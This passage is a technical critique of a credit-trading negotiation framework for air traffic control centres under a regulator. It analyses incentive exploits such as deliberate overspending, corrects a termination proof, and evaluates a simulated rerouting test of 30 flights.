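The solution is $R_1 = 4$ and $R_2 = 10$. Because $\kappa$ is public, centre 3 can now calculate exactly what a credit is worth to each of the other two.

The framework also requires each centre to follow several rules. A centre has to propose the best plan it can find under the effective cost rather than its own cost. It also has to value credits by the formula, make the choice with the highest current profit on each turn of the negotiation, and carry out the winning plan. Im and colleagues describe such agents as "self-interested but protocol-compliant".

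A regulator that knows the congestion costs, the reserves and $\kappa$ could predict every choice that compliant centres would make in the negotiation. It could also skip the negotiation and search for the plan with the lowest system cost itself, so private information can't be the reason to negotiate. Two other possible reasons are that the centres can divide the work of searching for plans, and that they may accept a plan they proposed and bargained over more readily than one imposed on them.

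### How much autonomy is left

Im and colleagues argue that their regulator guides the centres without deciding for them. The centres write every plan on the list and choose the winner, and the regulator cannot add a plan, veto one or assign a route. If the first negotiation produces an agreement that every centre can handle, the regulator never changes the coordination factor. Existing methods with system-wide guarantees usually rely on a central body to determine or enforce the final decision, so this would be a real difference.

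The objection is that the regulator prescribes what the centres try to achieve, even if they write their own proposals. Suppose each of three centres has gained one unit of weight, so that $w = (1, 1, 1)$ and $\alpha = 4$. A centre's own congestion then makes up half of its effective cost, and each of the other two centres' congestion makes up a quarter. At $w = (3, 3, 3)$, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. As the rounds continue, the centres come close to minimising the same weighted sum, and little of the original conflict is left to negotiate.

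Im and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between intervention and autonomy. Their framework preserves a decentralised procedure, in which several parties search for plans and bargain over them, but it does not preserve self-interest once the weights have become large. Centres that wanted a part in the planning still have one, but those that wanted to protect their own airspace have much less to gain from taking part.

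The effect of adopting the framework also depends on who the regulator is. The FAA's Command Center would use its existing authority more sparingly, while centres in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region would accept a new constraint.

Even a powerful regulator would find it hard to tell whether a centre was following the effective cost when proposing. There are 5<sup>30</sup> possible plans, so a centre that kept proposing its own favourite could say that its software had found nothing better. The regulator could at least compare the proposal with the other proposed plans, including those from earlier rounds. If one of them had a lower effective cost for the centre, the centre should have proposed that plan or a better one.

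### Running short on purpose

The rules give more weight to a centre that runs short and excuse it from paying what it promised, so centres have an incentive to overspend deliberately.

Suppose centres A and B hold four credits each and $\kappa$ is 0.25, so a credit is worth one unit of congestion to each. Only two plans are possible.

| Plan | A's congestion | B's congestion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
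| P | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Q | 6 | 2 | 8 |

In the first round, A proposes P and B proposes Q. They negotiate with a trading unit of one credit, and A goes first. If both follow the rules, A gives in on its fourth turn. Q wins, B pays A two credits, and each centre has a final cost of 4. Both centres are within their reserves, so the process ends there.

Suppose A keeps choosing P on its fourth, fifth and sixth turns, although Q would be better for it at the current prices. B gives in after the sixth turn, so plan P wins and A owes five credits. If A had to pay them, its final cost would be 6, worse than the 4 it would have had by following the rules. But A has only four credits, so the agreement fails and the coordination factor becomes $(1, 0)$.

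In the second round, A follows the rules. B must now use the average of the two centres' congestion, which is 6.5 for P and 4 for Q. It still proposes Q, but prefers it by only 2.5 units, down from 10 in the first round. A still prefers P by 5 units, so this time B gives in first. Plan P wins, and A pays one credit, which it can afford.

| | Plan adopted | Payment | A's final cost | B's final cost | System cost |
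|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A follows the rules | Q | B pays 2 credits | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A overspends in the first round | P | A pays 1 credit | 2 | 11 | 13 |

Overspending halves A's cost and leaves an optimality gap of 5. The risk to A is small because its own shortfall is enough to cancel the agreement.

The exploit works only because B obeys. If B bargained according to its own congestion in the second round, it would again prefer Q by 10 units, Q would win, and A would have gained nothing. The rules therefore put the compliant centre at a disadvantage and give it a reason to stop complying.

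Deliberate overspending does not always harm traffic as a whole. Suppose a third plan, M, has congestion of 2.5 for A and 5 for B. Neither centre would propose it in the first round, because each prefers another plan. If both follow the rules, they can afford to settle on Q and never consider M. If A overspends, B has to propose M in the second round, because M has the lowest average congestion. M wins without any payment. A's final cost falls from 4 to 2.5 and B's rises from 4 to 5, so the system cost falls from 8 to 7.5. Here, A's dishonesty triggers the search for a better plan that the framework is meant to produce.

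These examples prove that the exploit is possible but don't show that it would be common. Im and colleagues assume that agents comply, and leave robustness against malicious or non-compliant agents to future work. Their earlier paper on TACo also excluded agents that plan ahead or deliberately influence the negotiation.

This is a known type of weakness. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) points out that if an authority allocates something once, without payments, according to how urgently people say they need it, everyone will claim the greatest possible urgency. Reporting a shortfall is also a claim of urgency, and participants can do it without penalty in a round that does not count.

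Pretending can require a much greater sacrifice. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) study a regulator who pays people to make greener choices, such as taking a train instead of driving, and who uses their past choices to estimate how large a payment each person needs. Someone who already likes trains could get a larger payment by posing as a committed driver, but would have to keep driving to be convincing. They prove that this requirement limits what a person can gain from pretending, and that the limit is stricter when the regulator finds it harder to tell types of people apart. Centre A makes no such sacrifice, because it never has to operate under plan P at a price of five credits.

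### Making compliance worthwhile

One simple repair is to stop centres from promising credits they do not have. Elokda and colleagues describe karma economies, in which people use tokens to bid for a scarce resource, such as a fast lane on a motorway, and cannot bid more tokens than they hold. The winners' tokens go back to the users, so anyone who wins today has fewer tokens tomorrow. This limit would have stopped A from overspending. But it would also prevent shortfalls, which the regulator uses to set the coordination factor. The regulator could instead watch for centres that reach their limit, although a centre might also do that on purpose.

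Repricing credits as Uniswap reprices coins would have a similar effect. For a centre with four credits, giving up three would be equivalent to $3/\kappa$ units of congestion, compared with $0.75/\kappa$ under the present formula. No amount of congestion would justify giving up the fourth. But the proof that TACo ends would no longer apply, because it relies on a constant credit value.

The regulator could also penalise failed rounds. A gained 2 units by overspending, so it would have had no reason to overspend if it had lost three of its four credits for a shortfall. But honest centres also run short, especially those with small reserves, which the coordination factor is supposed to help.

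Checking the centres' choices might work better. On its fourth turn, A chose P when P would have cost it 4 and Q only 3. A regulator who knew the congestion costs and could trust the formula for credit values would recognise this as a violation. But if credits were worth less to A than the formula gives, the choice could have been honest, and only A would know.

The most thorough solution is a payment rule that makes it worthwhile for agents to follow the procedure. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) addresses the problem that an agent can replace its true cost function with a false one and then follow every step correctly, which is very hard to detect. Its payment rule charges each agent for the cost its presence imposes on the others. Calculating the charges takes one run of the algorithm with all the agents and one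 more for each agent left out in turn, so three centres would need four runs. A central authority selects the outcome and calculates the payments.

Two other papers have similar aims. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) uses approximate taxes to give strategic agents a reason to carry out their part of an algorithm. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) designs payments that keep an agent's possible gain from manipulation below a fixed bound. All three papers focus on quantities that vary continuously, such as the output of a power station. Control centres choose among a few separate routes for each flight, so the results would need new proofs before a regulator could rely on them here.

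## How strongly to intervene, and what the proofs guarantee

Even if every centre follows the rules, the regulator must still choose the tax parameter $\kappa$, which controls how often agreements fail and how often the coordination factor changes. Im cites two results that should guide this choice: a proof that the negotiation ends after a limited number of rounds, and a bound on how far the resulting plan can be from optimal. The proof contains an error, but a slightly weaker version of the result holds. The bound is valid but often too loose to be useful.

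### The two published claims

Both results depend on $B_{\max}$, the most that any one centre's congestion can vary between plans. If one centre's congestion ranges from 5 under its best plan to 25 under its worst, and no other centre's varies by more, $B_{\max}$ is 20.

The number $\alpha_r$ is 1 plus the total of the regulator's weights in round $r$. It starts at 1 and each failed round adds 1, so $\alpha_r = r$. The last quantity, $\delta_r$, measures how far the weights are from treating all $n$ centres equally:

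$$\delta_r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{w_i}{\alpha_r} - \frac{1}{n} \right|.$$

The published claims are that the number of rounds is at most

$$\lceil \kappa B_{\max} \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and that a plan adopted in round $r$ has an optimality gap of at most

$$n B_{\max}\left(\delta_r + \frac{1}{\alpha_r}\right).$$

By the first formula, a regulator who wanted at most ten rounds could set $\kappa$ as high as 0.5 when $B_{\max}$ is 20. The regulator has to estimate $B_{\max}$, because nobody can check all $10^{21}$ plans for 30 flights. An overestimate keeps the number of rounds within the limit, but leads to a lower $\kappa$ and so less intervention.

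### An error in the proof that the rounds end

The proof relies on the proposed plans becoming more alike as the weights grow. Each centre then has less reason to pay for one plan over another, and eventually no payment exceeds the payer's reserve.

Centre $i$'s effective cost in round $r$ is $(J_i(o) + S(o))/\alpha_r$, where $S(o) = \sum_j w_j J_j(o)$ is the same for all centres. The first lemma is that, for every centre, any two proposals in round $r$ differ in effective cost by at most $B_{\max}/\alpha_r$. But the published proof allows $S$ to differ between the two proposals by as much as $\alpha_r B_{\max}$. Dividing that by $\alpha_r$ leaves $B_{\max}$, which is the same in every round.

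The lemma is also false as stated. Suppose two centres reach round 2 with weights $(1, 0)$, and the only two plans have congestion $(0, 10)$ and $(9, 0)$. Centre 1 considers only its own congestion and proposes the first plan. Centre 2 minimises the average of the two centres' congestion and proposes the second. The plans differ by 9 in centre 1's effective cost, but the lemma's bound is $10/2 = 5$.

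A weaker version follows from the fact that each centre proposes the plan with the lowest effective cost for itself. Let $o_i$ and $o_j$ be the proposals of centres $i$ and $j$. Centre $i$ could have proposed $o_j$ but did not, so

$$J_i(o_i) + S(o_i) \le J_i(o_j) + S(o_j).$$

Rearranging gives

$$S(o_i) - S(o_j) \le J_i(o_j) - J_i(o_i) \le B_{\max}.$$

The same argument for centre $j$ limits the difference in the other direction. The shared parts of any two proposals therefore differ by at most $B_{\max}$, however large the weights are. A centre's own congestion also differs by at most $B_{\max}$ between the two plans, so its effective cost differs by at most

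$$\frac{B_{\max} + B_{\max}}{\alpha_r} = \frac{2B_{\max}}{\alpha_r}.$$

This is twice the published figure, but it does shrink as the rounds go on.

### From similar plans to affordable payments

The next step in the published proof assumes that TACo never leaves a centre worse off than it would have been under its best alternative without payments. Im and colleagues make a weaker claim, procedural rationality, which means that each choice an agent makes is its best one given the current promises. In their two-agent example, agent 2 ended up worse off than under its best alternative.

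Fortunately, the proof only needs a limit on what a centre pays, and TACo's own rules provide one. Suppose the list contains $m$ plans, with effective costs of $C_1, \dots, C_m$ for a certain centre, and let $D$ be the largest difference between these costs. Let $q_k$ be the net number of credits the centre would pay if plan $k$ won. A full round of turns leaves the sum of these promises unchanged, and just before the centre's own turn the sum is never above zero. If the centre now chooses plan $j$, that plan must be at least as good for it as every other plan $k$:

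$$C_j + b\,q_j \le C_k + b\,q_k.$$

Averaging the right-hand side over all $m$ plans gives

$$b\,q_j \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} C_k - C_j \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)D.$$

The choice itself adds $(n-1)d$ credits to the promise, and later choices by other centres can only reduce it. Allowing for cuts in the trading unit during the auction, the centre never pays more than

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{D}{b} + (n-1)\,d_0$$

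credits, where $d_0$ is the initial trading unit.

The corrected lemma gives $D \le 2B_{\max}/\alpha_r$, and the framework sets $1/b_i = \kappa R_i$. Once $\alpha_r$ reaches $2\kappa B_{\max}$, the first term is at most $(1 - 1/m)R_i$, which leaves $R_i/m$ credits to cover the second. That is enough if the reserve is at least $m(n-1)d_0$. For three centres, three plans and a trading unit of one credit, each centre needs at least six credits. The negotiation then ends within

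$$\lceil 2\kappa B_{\max} \rceil$$

rounds. A centre with a smaller reserve may still overspend at that point, because every time it makes a choice it promises two credits at once.

The regulator who wanted at most ten rounds with $B_{\max} = 20$ should therefore set $\kappa$ no higher than 0.25.

This argument assumes that each centre finds its best plan, which may be unrealistic. Beiser, Hecher and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASPaeroFlow* that choosing delays alone is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the effective cost of a centre's proposal is up to $g$ higher than that of another plan on the list, the difference between plans can be as large as $2B_{\max}/\alpha_r + g$. The error $g$ doesn't shrink as the weights grow. If it reaches about $1/\kappa$, the argument no longer limits the number of rounds, so a high $\kappa$ requires more accurate searches.

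The algebra only compares proposals with one another, so a remedy would take little extra work. Once all the proposals are visible, each centre could replace its own with any other that has a lower effective cost for it. The proof would then hold even if every centre had searched badly, though the plans themselves would be no better.

### How good the final plan has to be

The bound on the optimality gap does not depend on the faulty lemma. Some centre proposed the adopted plan because it had the lowest effective cost for that centre. Under the regulator's weights, the plan's cost therefore exceeds that of any other plan by at most $B_{\max}/\alpha_r$. Replacing those weights with equal ones changes the comparison by at most $\delta_r B_{\max}$. The system cost is $n$ times the equally weighted average, which gives the published formula. The proof again requires exact optimisation. Swapping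 proposals would not help here, because the comparison is with the best of all plans, not just those on the list.

How informative the bound is depends on the weights. The table shows it for three centres.

| Round | Weights $w$ | $\delta_r$ | Largest possible gap according to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | $6B_{\max}$ |
| 10 | (3, 3, 3) | 0.1 | $0.6B_{\max}$ |
| 10 | (5, 3, 1) | 0.43 | $1.6B_{\max}$ |
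| 10 | (9, 0, 0) | 1.23 | $4B_{\max}$ |

The gap between any two plans is at most $3B_{\max}$, since it is the sum of three differences of at most $B_{\max}$ each. Even the worst possible plan therefore satisfies the bounds of $4B_{\max}$ and $6B_{\max}$, so these bounds guarantee nothing. The bound for any agreement reached in the first round is of this kind.

With equal weights, $\delta_r = 1/r$ and the bound becomes $2nB_{\max}/r$. Three centres would need 12 rounds to guarantee a gap of at most half of $B_{\max}$, and 60 rounds for a tenth of it. But the weights go to the centres that run short of credits, so there is no reason to expect equal weights. If the same centre runs short every time, the weights become more lopsided. With weights of (9, 0, 0), centres 1 and 2 ignore centre 3's congestion when they propose plans. There is then a real danger that the gap itself is large, not just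 the bound on it.

A regulator has to choose $\kappa$ before knowing how the weights will develop. For this purpose, the framework offers a "practical" formula that replaces $\delta_r$ with its largest possible value, $2(1 - 1/n)$. For a target gap $\tau$, it requires

$$\kappa \ge \frac{1}{B_{\max}} \left\lceil \frac{nB_{\max}}{\tau - 2(n-1)B_{\max}} \right\rceil.$$

The formula works only if the target $\tau$ is greater than $2(n-1)B_{\max}$. No gap can exceed $nB_{\max}$, and $2(n-1)$ is at least $n$ when there are two or more centres, so every plan already meets any target allowed by the formula, which therefore gives a regulator no guidance. With three centres, for example, the target must be above $4B_{\max}$, but no gap can exceed $3B_{\max}$.

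### Why a shortage of credits is the wrong trigger

The regulator intervenes only when a centre cannot pay for the agreement. It can therefore intervene when the agreed plan is the best available, and fail to intervene when a bad plan costs little to agree on.

Suppose centres A and B hold 10 credits each and trade in units of one credit. There are three possible plans.

| Plan | A's congestion | B's congestion | Total |
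|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 2 |

M is far better than the other two plans, but neither centre proposes it in the first round because each slightly prefers another plan. A proposes X and B proposes Y.

If $\kappa$ is 0.05, a credit is worth 2 units of congestion to each centre. A goes first, B gives in on its third turn, and A pays two credits for X. Both centres are well within their reserves, so the process ends with a system cost of 9 and an optimality gap of 7.

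If $\kappa$ is 0.25, a credit is worth only 0.4 units, and B holds out longer. X wins again, but A would owe 11 credits and has only 10, so the agreement fails and the weights become $(1, 0)$. In the second round, B has to count A's congestion as much as its own, so it proposes M. A gives in on its third turn, and B pays it one credit. The system cost is 2, the lowest possible, which is what the higher $\kappa$ was meant to achieve.

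Now suppose a storm closes the route that M depends on. The first round is exactly the same as before, but X is now the best plan available. With $\kappa = 0.05$, the centres adopt it at once. With $\kappa = 0.25$, A is again one credit short and the regulator intervenes. B's average is 4.5 for X and 5 for Y, so in the second round both centres propose X and adopt it without payment.

| | $\kappa$ | Payment agreed in round 1 | Plan adopted | System cost | Lowest possible system cost |
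|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M available | 0.05 | 2 credits | X | 9 | 2 |
| M available | 0.25 | 11 credits (not affordable) | M | 2 | 2 |
| M closed | 0.05 | 2 credits | X | 9 | 9 |
| M closed | 0.25 | 11 credits (not affordable) | X | 9 | 9 |

When M is closed, the extra round does not improve traffic and makes the outcome less fair. With the lower $\kappa$, the two credits leave A with a final cost of 4 and B with 5. With the higher $\kappa$, A ends with 0 and B with 9. The Gini index rises from 0.06 to 0.5, the maximum for two centres.

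The payments show how strongly the centres disagree about the listed plans. They contain no information about plans nobody has proposed, so the regulator sees the same two credits whether the gap is 7 or 0. In this example, the centres start a second round if $\kappa$ is above about 0.233. That threshold depends on how much B objects to X, not on how much better M would be.

Raising $\kappa$ allows more rounds but doesn't ensure that they happen or improve the plan. The framework's guide for regulators suggests enforcing a minimum number of rounds to guarantee a small gap, but the framework's own procedure stops at the first affordable agreement. The regulator couldn't simply order another round either, because the rule for updating the weights divides by the total shortfall, which is zero once an agreement is affordable.

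The bargaining also becomes less precise in later rounds, because the differences in effective cost shrink as the weights grow while the value of a credit stays the same. Im and colleagues warn that when costs are small relative to the trading unit and the tolerance for ending the auction, the trading steps can matter more than the costs. A regulator who expects many rounds should therefore reduce the trading unit and the tolerance as the rounds go on.

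### What a regulator can rely on

The proofs guarantee that the negotiation will end within $\lceil 2\kappa B_{\max} \rceil$ rounds and that every centre will be able to pay what it owes, if every centre follows the rules, has a sufficient reserve and proposes a plan at least as good for itself as the others on the list. This is narrower than Im's claim that under this framework "limited intervention ensures system-level guarantees". A regulator can use the limit on rounds to meet a deadline if it also knows how long a round takes.

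No value of $\kappa$ guarantees a low system cost. The regulator can only check the result afterwards, by putting the final weights into the bound on the gap. A bound well below $nB_{\max}$ gives real assurance, but the bound never provides this if the centres agreed in the first or second round.

The first round also provides another check with no extra work. Each centre's own proposal shows the lowest congestion it could have. No plan can have a system cost below the sum of these minimums, so the agreed plan's system cost minus that sum is an upper limit on the gap between the agreed plan and the best possible one. In the example, the sum is 0 and X has a system cost of 9, so the gap is at most 9. This justifies looking for a better plan but doesn't show whether one exists.

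### What a different trigger would require

Alternatively, the regulator could intervene when the agreed plan's system cost is too high, but it would need to know what cost is achievable. Beiser and colleagues note that some large models of flow management can be solved exactly by exploiting their structure. But exact methods struggle even with small cases when the planner can also redraw the sectors. In their study, redrawing sectors improved solutions more than delaying or rerouting flights did, so a benchmark that treated the sectors as fixed could make a plan look nearly optimal when opening another sector would have been much better.

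Their own method deals with one overloaded sector at a time. In a typical setting, it considers two flights, delays of up to five time steps, three routes per flight and two ways to split the sector, and solves that small problem exactly before moving on to the next. A regulator could use such a method to show that an agreed plan can be improved, by finding one with a lower system cost, but if the search fails, a better plan may still exist. A regulator that found a better plan would want to add it to the list, which the present framework does not allow.

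The new trigger would also need a new rule for the weights, since the current one works only when a centre has run short. The simplest rule would add $1/n$ to every centre's weight after each unsatisfactory round. The weights would stay equal, and the guarantee of $2nB_{\max}/r$ would apply. Instead of waiting 60 rounds, the regulator could start with equal weights that add up to 59, but the centres would then have very little to negotiate from the start.

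Instead of setting weights, a regulator could charge each agent for the harm it does to others. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, study a charge that the regulator adjusts while the agents are still adapting to it. Let $p_k$ be the charge at step $k$ and $x_k$ the agents' actions. The new charge is a mixture of the old one and the current externality $e(x_k)$, which is the effect of a small change in an agent's action on the system cost, minus its effect on the agent's own cost:

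$$p_{k+1} = (1 - \beta_k)\,p_k + \beta_k\, e(x_k).$$

In the earlier example of the wide and narrow roads, if a fraction $x$ of drivers takes the narrow road, each of them spends $x$ hours on it. One more driver delays the others by a total of $x$, so the externality is $x$. If the toll starts at zero, $\beta$ is 1/4 and the drivers settle after each change, the toll, expressed in hours, rises to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and approaches 0.5. The share of drivers on the narrow road falls from 1 towards one half, which gives the lowest average travel time.

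Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if such charges stop changing, the resulting equilibrium has the lowest possible system cost. This holds because the charge keeps changing for as long as it differs from the harm. The credit trigger lacks this guarantee. They contrast their method with the more common approach of adjusting charges in whichever direction lowers the system cost, which can get stuck at an inefficient outcome even with two roads.

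Their proof requires a single equilibrium for every set of charges, actions that can vary continuously, and a strictly convex system cost, which rules out separate low points. To ensure that the charges settle, they also assume that the agents adapt faster than the charges change, along with some further conditions. The regulator of the control centres could probably obtain the necessary cost data, since the framework calculates congestion from shared traffic data. But each flight has only a few separate routes, so a small change in a charge may have no effect or may suddenly move a flight into another centre's airspace. There may also be several equilibria, and the proof would not show which one the centres would reach.

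Im proposes a related approach for such cases, in which the regulator plans a sequence of incentives that leads agents from one equilibrium to a better one without passing through an unsafe state. Im has demonstrated this only in a toy example, and the approach requires the regulator to know in advance which equilibrium it wants.

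## A simulated test: rerouting 30 flights through three US control centres

Im and colleagues tested their framework on a simulated variant of the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program. In the original program, airlines submit several possible routes for a flight and a central authority picks one. In the variant, three control centres negotiate over the routes instead. Stronger intervention by the regulator usually led to a better plan, but all 10,000 trials used the same 30 flights.

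### How the existing program assigns routes

The FAA designed the program for times when storms or heavy demand leave too little room in part of the airspace. The Command Center marks out one or more constrained areas and limits how many flights may enter each. For a north-south line of thunderstorms, it might create one area for the storm and two more for the traffic passing on either side, according to the FAA's guide for airlines, *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2014).

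An airline lists the routes it would accept for a flight and gives each one a relative cost, measured in minutes of ground delay. The guide's example is a flight from Denver to Washington with seven options, with ratings from 0 for the preferred route to 120 for the last. This means the airline would rather wait up to two hours on the ground for its preferred route than take the last one without delay. It can also attach conditions to an option, such as the hours when it is valid. Submitting a list is voluntary, and an airline can still file a single flight plan as usual.

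The software takes the flights in the order in which they were due to reach the constrained areas. For each option, it adds the relative cost to the ground delay that the flight would need on that route, then assigns the option with the lowest sum. Ball (2018), in *Decision Support Capabilities for Effective Application of Collaborative Trajectory Options Programs (CTOP)*, gives an example with three options:

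| Option | Relative cost | Ground delay needed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The flight gets option 2. The FAA's standing order (2025) then requires the airline to file a flight plan that matches this option, but still allows it to substitute one of its flights for another.

Im and colleagues are right that this procedure ignores the control centres' route preferences, but the centres have some influence. The order requires the Command Center to identify the constraint with local facilities, and the centres can ask for changes once the program is running.

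### Central assignment can be inefficient too

Ball also describes a simple case in which the program performs badly. One flight a minute is due to enter an area that can take only one every two minutes, and each flight could avoid the area by a detour equivalent to ten minutes of ground delay. The first flights wait, and the queue grows until the wait reaches ten minutes. After that, every flight either waits ten minutes or takes the detour. The first 25 flights lose the equivalent of 195 minutes in total. If the software instead sent every second flight on the detour from the start, the others would not have to wait, and the twelve detours would bring the total to 120 minutes.

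The software gives each flight its own best option without accounting for the delay this causes to the flights behind it. A central authority can therefore produce much the same result as selfish choices would. In *Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)*, Estes and Ball (2019) propose counting the benefit to later flights, and they found substantial savings in simulation.

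They also point out that an airline can gain by hiding an option. Suppose one airline operates the twelfth and nineteenth flights in this queue. If it declares the detour for both, the software diverts the twelfth flight and holds the nineteenth for ten minutes, for a total cost of 20. If it doesn't declare the detour for the twelfth flight, the software gives that flight a slot 11 minutes after its scheduled time. The airline can then move the nineteenth flight into that slot, where it waits only four minutes, and send the twelfth by the detour after all, for a total cost of 14.

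### Why airlines rarely submit options

The FAA introduced the program in 2014, but Ball reported four years later that regular and widespread use had been slow to develop. Estes and Ball suggest this is because the program is complicated, places a substantial burden on the FAA and airlines, and lacks a clear benefit in particular situations.

*Demonstrating Early-Adopter Benefits of Submitting Multiple Trajectory Options for Airlines*, by Hodell, Brasil and colleagues (2020), describes a further obstacle: most airlines had no procedure for producing sets of routes, and little reason to invest in one while traffic managers seldom used the program. Traffic managers in turn had less reason to use it, because it works best when airlines submit options. This resembles a stable but poor outcome in which neither side gains much by moving first.

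The program still has its own section in the FAA's 2025 order, and an FAA presentation on the planned replacement for its flow management software includes a service for it. Meanwhile, the agency has begun to use another central planning tool, SMART, which predicts traffic conflicts and recommends changes to schedules and routes before departure. It started limited operations around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* reports that FAA staff review every recommendation and that managers at local facilities may decline them. Unlike the centres in the simulation, these facilities don't negotiate with one another.

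### Three centres in place of one authority

The simulated agents are the centres that control the airspace around Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta, three of the 20 centres in the continental United States. They have to agree on routes for 30 flights that each cross all three centres' airspace. Im and colleagues generated five route options for each flight by connecting waypoints into feasible paths. A centre proposes a bundle, which assigns every flight one of its five options.

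Each centre's cost is a traffic complexity score computed from the leading eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. The matrix records how the traffic data vary together, and its leading eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. The system cost is the sum of the three centres' scores.

This cost omits the airlines' preferences, which are the defining feature of the real program. A bundle that sends a flight on a long detour counts as no worse than one of equal complexity that keeps it on its preferred route. The Gini index in this test measures fairness among centres, not airlines, so a plan could score well even if most of the detours fell on one airline.

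There are too many bundles to check each one, so each centre searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising plans. The centres then trade credits over the three proposals and start another round if any centre runs short of credits.

The trials differ in two settings. Each centre's reserve is a random number of credits between 1 and 20, and the tax parameter $\kappa$ is between 0.1 and 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a centre can give up credits worth at most 10 units of complexity to it. With $\kappa = 100$, the limit is 0.01 units, so even a slight disagreement can push the credits needed for an agreement above the limit.

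Neither setting affects the proposals in the first round, so each centre starts all 10,000 trials with the same problem. Its first proposal can vary only because the genetic algorithm relies partly on chance. Running so many trials shows precisely how the settings affect this one set of flights, but adds no evidence about other traffic.

### What happened when the regulator intervened

Im and colleagues grouped the trials by the average value of a credit. In the group with the highest values, 98.44% of trials ended after one round. The regulator almost never changed the weights in this group, so its results show how the centres perform when they simply negotiate.

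In the group with the lowest credit values, 90.28% of trials ended with a lower system cost than the first round's agreement, and 79.08% ended with a lower Gini index. At least 69% therefore improved on both. These percentages count improvements of any size, so they don't show how large the improvements were.

A few trials ended with a worse plan than they started with. This can happen when a plan that helps the centres short of credits harms another centre more than it helps them. The centres also negotiate only over the latest proposals. Keeping earlier plans on the list would let them return to one that turned out to be better.

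### Better plans or better choices

The study compares the framework with four other methods.

| Method | Plans available | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Central optimiser | All bundles | Lowest system cost that the search finds |
| First come, first served | All bundles | Most efficient option for each flight, in order of scheduled departure |
| Voting | The three first-round proposals | Most votes, with ties broken at random |
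| Cooperative selection | The three first-round proposals | Lowest system cost |

Cooperative selection is the most informative comparison because it always takes the best of the first three plans, and no negotiation over those plans could have a lower system cost. The framework did about as well when $\kappa$ was in the lowest quarter of its range, below roughly 0.6, so the centres were already choosing well from a limited list. At higher values of $\kappa$, both system cost and the Gini index fell below the levels that cooperative selection achieved, and this further gain must come mainly from new plans.

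But a regulator could also obtain new plans by asking all the centres to give one another's complexity equal weight from the start. The centres could then choose the proposal with the lowest system cost, without credits or failed rounds. Im and colleagues did not include this simpler method, so it remains unclear whether trading credits adds value and whether credit shortages are a good way to decide whose costs should get more weight.

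Voting did considerably worse on system cost, and its results varied widely. This is unsurprising, because each centre normally votes for its own proposal, which leaves the choice to chance. With a low $\kappa$, and so little intervention, the framework had about the same system cost as first come, first served, but was fairer. First come, first served is only a rough stand-in for the existing program, which would consider the airlines' relative costs and the ground delay on each route.

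When $\kappa$ was in the highest quarter of its range, above about 18, the framework came close to the central optimiser on both system cost and fairness. Im and colleagues conclude that it can be nearly optimal while preserving the centres' autonomy. These two claims are in tension, because the centres have the least freedom to pursue their own interests in the trials with the most intervention.

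Whether the framework is "nearly optimal" also depends on how good the central optimiser is. In some runs the framework did slightly better than the central plan, which would be impossible if that plan were the best available. Im and colleagues attribute this to chance in the genetic search, but it means the true optimality gap may be larger than the measured one. The one-day test over Brest had the same weakness, and the sectors' advantage there disappeared when they were compared with a proper optimiser.

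### How much the bounds and run times tell a regulator

Im and colleagues found that no trial exceeded their published limits on the number of rounds or the optimality gap. The result for rounds is mildly encouraging, because the published limit is only about half the corrected one. The corrected limit also assumes that each centre has at least six credits, but negotiations also ended in the roughly three-fifths of trials where at least one centre had fewer.

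The check on the optimality gap is much less informative, because the trials that ended in one round would have passed it even with the worst possible bundle.

The calculations took a median of 4.0 seconds in total, and 95% of trials took no more than 48.6 seconds. Searching for proposals accounted for more than 99.99% of the total time, while trading credits took a median of 0.03 milliseconds. Im and colleagues consider this fast enough for decisions made within minutes.

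A real negotiation would take longer. The reported search time is an average over the three centres, but trading cannot begin until the slowest has finished. The figures also leave out communication time. At the waypoint study's rate of one broadcast per second, a negotiation of 20 steps would take 20 seconds. If staff had to approve the proposals, that would add more time.

### What the next test should include

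The most urgent need is a test on more traffic, covering many days, including quiet, busy and stormy ones, with results reported separately for each type. Researchers should also choose $\kappa$ using one set of days and test it on another, because a regulator has to set it before knowing the traffic. The mix of flights matters too, because when every flight crosses every centre, the whole plan affects each centre, whereas many real flights would affect only one or two.

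More centres could make the procedure much slower. Each failed round adds one unit of weight in total, so bringing every centre's weight up to 1 takes at least three failed rounds with three centres and at least 20 rounds with 20 centres.

Hodell and colleagues' study is a useful model for this scenario. They used recorded traffic to simulate 185 flights bound for New York's LaGuardia airport, and radar data to add a storm that partly blocked the route from the west. The airport could accept 36 flights an hour, but only four from that direction. Twelve specialists from airlines and the FAA took part in a workshop on the results. The runs differed in whether all, some or no airlines submitted options, and in one run the specialists picked the routes themselves. Their choices performed about as well overall as the software's, though the software needed fewer reroutes and less extra flying time.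 Airlines that submitted options gained the most when few others did, and the remaining airlines also benefited.

A similar exercise with control-centre staff could test whether they would accept the framework's plans. It should include ground delays and the airlines' relative costs, so that a long detour made for a small reduction in complexity would be noticed.

Safety needs a separate measure because the complexity score has no threshold above which a plan is unacceptable. The test could use the overload measure from the sector overload game, reject any plan that causes an overload, and report how often the centres failed to find an acceptable plan.

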